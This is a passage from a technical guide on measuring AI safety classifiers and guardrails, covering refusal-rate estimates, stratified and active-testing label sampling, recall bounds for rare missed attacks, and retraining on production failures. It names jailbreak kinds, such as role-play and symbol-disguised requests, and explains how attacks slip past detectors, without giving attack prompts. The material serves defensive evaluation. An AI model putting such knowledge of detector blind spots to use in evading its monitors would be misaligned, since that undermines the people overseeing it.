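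An increase of 0.38 points is only 19 conversations. Treated as a simple count, it has a Wilson interval of 0.24% to 0.59%. The researchers had set the thresholds on two other datasets, so the traffic sample was still an independent test. But an average over all traffic can hide a larger increase for some users. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for harmless chemistry questions, so a team whose customers are chemists should sample those questions separately.

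The paper's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype, which withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful questions in a field. But that prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The later version, with the 0.38-point increase in refusals, faced automated attacks, and fewer than 5% of them succeeded. The paper therefore doesn't show that a single classifier had both the prototype's resistance to human attackers and the later version's refusal rate.

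Cunningham and colleagues measured the newer system's 0.05% flag rate over December 2025 by shadow deployment, in which a classifier processes live traffic but its decisions don't affect users. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain only two or three flags. Measuring the rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 190,000 conversations, which is practical only because no one has to label them all.

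### Dividing the pool before labelling it

Finding the detector's mistakes among unlabelled messages takes more effort. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, reduce the work with stratified sampling. The team runs the classifier on the whole pool, divides the messages into groups (strata) by score, and draws a random sample from each. It then weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the pool:

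estimated accuracy = W₁ × accuracy in group 1 + W₂ × accuracy in group 2 + …

The method saves labels when the groups are uniform. If the classifier were always right in one group and always wrong in the other, two labels would be enough to know its accuracy exactly.

Suppose a classifier is confident about 80% of a pool and right on 99% of those messages, but right on only 70% of the rest. Its true accuracy is 93.2%. To get the most precise estimate, the team should give each group labels in proportion to its weight times its standard deviation, √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)). For 500 labels, the choices compare as follows:

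| Method | Labels for confident cases | Labels for unsure cases | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 400 | about 100 | 1.13 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to group size | 400 | 100 | 1.00 points |
| Stratified, optimal division | 232 | 268 | 0.77 points |

A simple random sample would need about 1,080 labels to match the last row. Without the weights, the average over those 500 labels would be about 83%, which is ten points too low.

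Kumar and Raj don't know each group's accuracy in advance, so they first label a few messages from every group and use the results to divide the remaining budget. This can go wrong when mistakes are rare. If a team labels 30 confident cases and the classifier gets all of them right, which happens 74% of the time at 99% accuracy, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula gives that group no more labels. A safety team should set a minimum number of labels for every group, especially the one where it expects no mistakes.

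Kumar and Raj report that stratification cut the variance by more than 65% in several cases, and that estimating accuracy to within 1% took up to 60% fewer labels. The reductions were smaller in other cases, and they depend on how well the scores separate right decisions from wrong ones.

### Letting a second model choose

Active testing goes further and gives each message its own chance of selection. A second model, called the surrogate, estimates how likely each possible label is. The team uses these estimates to calculate the classifier's expected loss on each message, then samples messages in proportion to that loss. The team therefore labels mostly messages on which the two models disagree.

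The plain average over these messages would exaggerate the classifier's errors. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, correct for this by multiplying the loss on the m-th chosen message by a weight:

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × qₘ) − 1]

N is the number of messages in the pool, M is the number the team will label, and qₘ is the probability of drawing this message. If every remaining message had the same chance, the weight is 1 and the result is an ordinary average. If the team labels 500 messages from a pool of 10,000, a first message drawn with ten times the average chance gets a weight of 0.145. One drawn with a tenth of the average chance gets a weight of 9.55, because it stands for many similar messages that the team probably won't see. With these weights, the estimate is right on average even if the surrogate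 is poor, provided every message has some chance of selection.

Berrada and colleagues tested this on four text classification tasks, including hate speech, using versions of the language model Llama 2 as the classifiers. Active testing lowered the squared error of the estimate by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, so a random sample would need about 50% more labels to do as well. The surrogate could be a much smaller model that had seen only a few labelled examples, so the method needs little extra computation or labelling.

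Active testing did badly in one case, and the researchers traced this to a large number of wrong labels in the dataset. The likely reason is that a surrogate gives a small chance of selection to messages it predicts will be easy to classify. If the team draws such a message and its label is wrong, a large loss gets a large weight. The team should therefore have a second person check any surprising label with a high weight.

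A team normally runs active testing only once, so it also needs to estimate the error in its result. Berrada and colleagues do this by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time, so a team should treat them as somewhat too narrow. It should also save the selection probabilities with the labels, so that it can reuse the weighted sample to get an unbiased estimate for a later detector. That estimate will probably be less precise, because the team chose the messages to target the old detector's likely mistakes.

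### The attacks nobody has seen

None of these methods makes it easy to measure how many rare attacks a detector misses. If one message in a thousand is an attack, a random sample of 500 messages has a 61% chance of containing none.

The team can learn more by sampling flagged and unflagged messages separately. Suppose the detector flags 2,000 of 100,000 messages. The team labels 200 of the flagged messages and finds 10 attacks, or 5%, so the detector caught about 100 attacks in total (the 95% Wilson interval is 55 to 179). The team then labels 250 of the 98,000 unflagged messages and finds no attacks.

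Finding zero missed attacks in 250 messages is compatible with a rate of up to 1.19%, or nearly 1,200 missed attacks among 98,000 messages. If the detector caught 100 attacks, its recall could be anywhere from about 8% to 100%.

The classifier's scores can help find some of the attacks it missed. Say 3,000 of the unflagged messages scored just below the threshold, and the team labels 250 of them and finds 5 attacks. That suggests about 60 missed attacks in this group, so recall is probably no higher than about 63%. But even if the team labels 250 of the other 95,000 messages and finds no attacks, that group could still contain more than 1,100. The extra labels show a weakness in the classifier but don't raise the lower limit on recall.

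Active testing has the same difficulty. An attack that both the detector and the surrogate score as harmless is very unlikely to be selected. The weights make the estimate right on average over many runs, but most runs would miss such attacks and overestimate recall. A few runs would draw one, give it a very large weight and greatly underestimate recall.

To show that recall is at least 50%, the team would need to check about 2,900 unflagged messages and find no attacks. To show that it is at least 90%, the team would need to check more than 20,000 and find none, which would be unlikely even for a detector with 90% recall.

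The practical approach for most teams is to measure recall separately on each source of attacks collected elsewhere, and to limit the claim to attacks of those kinds. Labeling unflagged traffic then serves mainly to find kinds of attack that the corpus lacks. Finding even one can be worth more than its effect on the recall estimate, because it gives the team a new source of attacks.

### Using production failures twice

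A service's own failures are a natural source of new test examples, but engineers also want them for training. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese security company Sangfor that uses them for both. When its guardrail misses a new kind of threat, staff confirm the failure and supply at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into about 4,000 training examples, and the system retrains the guardrail. It releases the new version only if F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, and between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without handing them over to staff.

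The researchers also built test sets from production traffic. They set aside the examples that had started each round before drawing the test set, so no example was used for both. The training and test examples still represent the same threat, so a high score shows that the guardrail has learned that threat, but not how it will do on the next threat.

Their results do contain an answer to that question, because they tested every version on the threats that came later. The table gives F1 for each threat after the first:

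| New threat | Original guardrail | Last version before training on it | First version after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about territory | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58.0% | 68.7% | 97.0% |

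Learning earlier threats improved F1 on the next one by only 3 to 11 points. The system repairs known weaknesses quickly, but the middle column is a much better guide to how a guardrail will handle a new threat. Its scores may be slightly too low, since Ming and colleagues chose threats that had got past the guardrail in use. For other companies' guardrails, low scores on false claims about territory may also reflect a different policy, because Sangfor's categories follow the rules of the country where it operates.

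The figures in the last column may be slightly too high. The release rule requires 95%, so if the same examples decide the release and supply the published score, no released version can score below that. Better evidence comes from three test sets that the researchers built by reproducing published jailbreak methods. F1 on these sets rose from 71–82% for the original guardrail to 92–97% for the latest. These attacks didn't come from Sangfor's traffic, but they use the same three disguises that the guardrail had learned to recognize.

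A team can use its detector's failures for both training and testing if it handles them in the right order. When a new batch arrives, the team should first run the current detector on the whole batch and record the result, which measures performance on unfamiliar examples without using up any training data. It can then group the batch by source, such as the customer, the attacker's account or the template, and randomly assign whole sources to training or testing. It should do this before engineers read the examples or a language model rewrites them, and keep every rewrite in the same set as its original. If all the examples come from one attacker, the team can still use some to test the repair, but it needs another source to support a broader claim.

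Once engineers have studied the detector's mistakes on a test set, they should move those examples to the training data and replace them with newer production failures. This process can't measure recall across all traffic, because the known production failures include only attacks that somebody noticed.

### Getting more from a small set

A team that can't find more examples may be able to reuse the ones it has. Repeated cross-validation averages the scores from many random splits into training and test data. The variance of the average over K splits is

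variance = σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

where σ² is the variance of a single split's score and τ is the covariance between two splits. Further splits shrink the first term, but τ remains because all the splits come from the same data.

A common approximation for τ implies that, when each test part contains a fifth of the data, going beyond five splits helps little, and no number of splits can do better than a single test set five times as large. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) found a larger benefit in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*. On real data from medical images and language tasks, 20 splits reduced evaluation noise as much as a test set up to about 11 times larger would have. In simulations with 200 splits, the factor ranged from about 5 to 15, depending on the learning method. They also give a way to predict from the first few splits whether more will help.

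Resplitting is an improvement that takes little compute for a team choosing between two ways of training a small probe. It is less useful to a team that wants to know how good its finished detector is, because the average describes a training method and every split produces a different classifier. The team also can't retrain a guardrail it has bought, and retraining a large one 20 times would take a lot of compute. Resplitting doesn't add new data sources either. Fomin's cross-validated scores were very precise but still greatly overestimated performance on unfamiliar datasets.

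Another approach is to run a new model on only a small part of a large benchmark. Berrada and colleagues show how active testing can choose that part when all the examples already have labels. Other methods use earlier models' results to predict a new model's full score from a few items. This saves computing time, which matters for a large language model but much less for a classifier that needs little compute. It doesn't reduce the labelling work, because the full benchmark is already labelled.

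Such predictions also depend on the new detector making mistakes similar to those of earlier detectors. ProtectAI's detector and Llama Guard 3 had nearly opposite strengths in Fomin's tests, so a prediction based on detectors similar to one could be badly wrong about the other. The team should check the prediction against results on a random sample before relying on it, particularly when the new detector has a different design.

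### When to stop

The team can stop adding examples when no plausible result from the next batch would change what the team does. This point is easy to calculate for false alarms. Suppose the detector raises 10 false alarms on 10,000 ordinary messages, so its true rate is probably between 0.05% and 0.18%. A service with 100,000 messages a day would then have about 54 to 184 false alarms a day. If the reviewers can handle 200, a larger sample would only make the estimate more precise.

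The accuracy of a recall estimate depends more on the number of sources. If recall varies between sources with a standard deviation of 21 points, as it did for Fomin's probe, the standard error of the average is at least 8.6 points with 6 sources and 4.3 with 24. Halving it again would take 96 sources, and few teams could find that many. Looking at the sources one by one is usually more useful. If the detector catches only half of the attacks from an important source, the team knows what to fix without collecting another hundred examples.

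If results from several new sources in a row fall within the range predicted from earlier sources, another source of the same kind will probably add little. The team can then stop enlarging the corpus and label recent attacks to replace old ones, since a corpus that was varied enough last year may contain none of the methods attackers use now.
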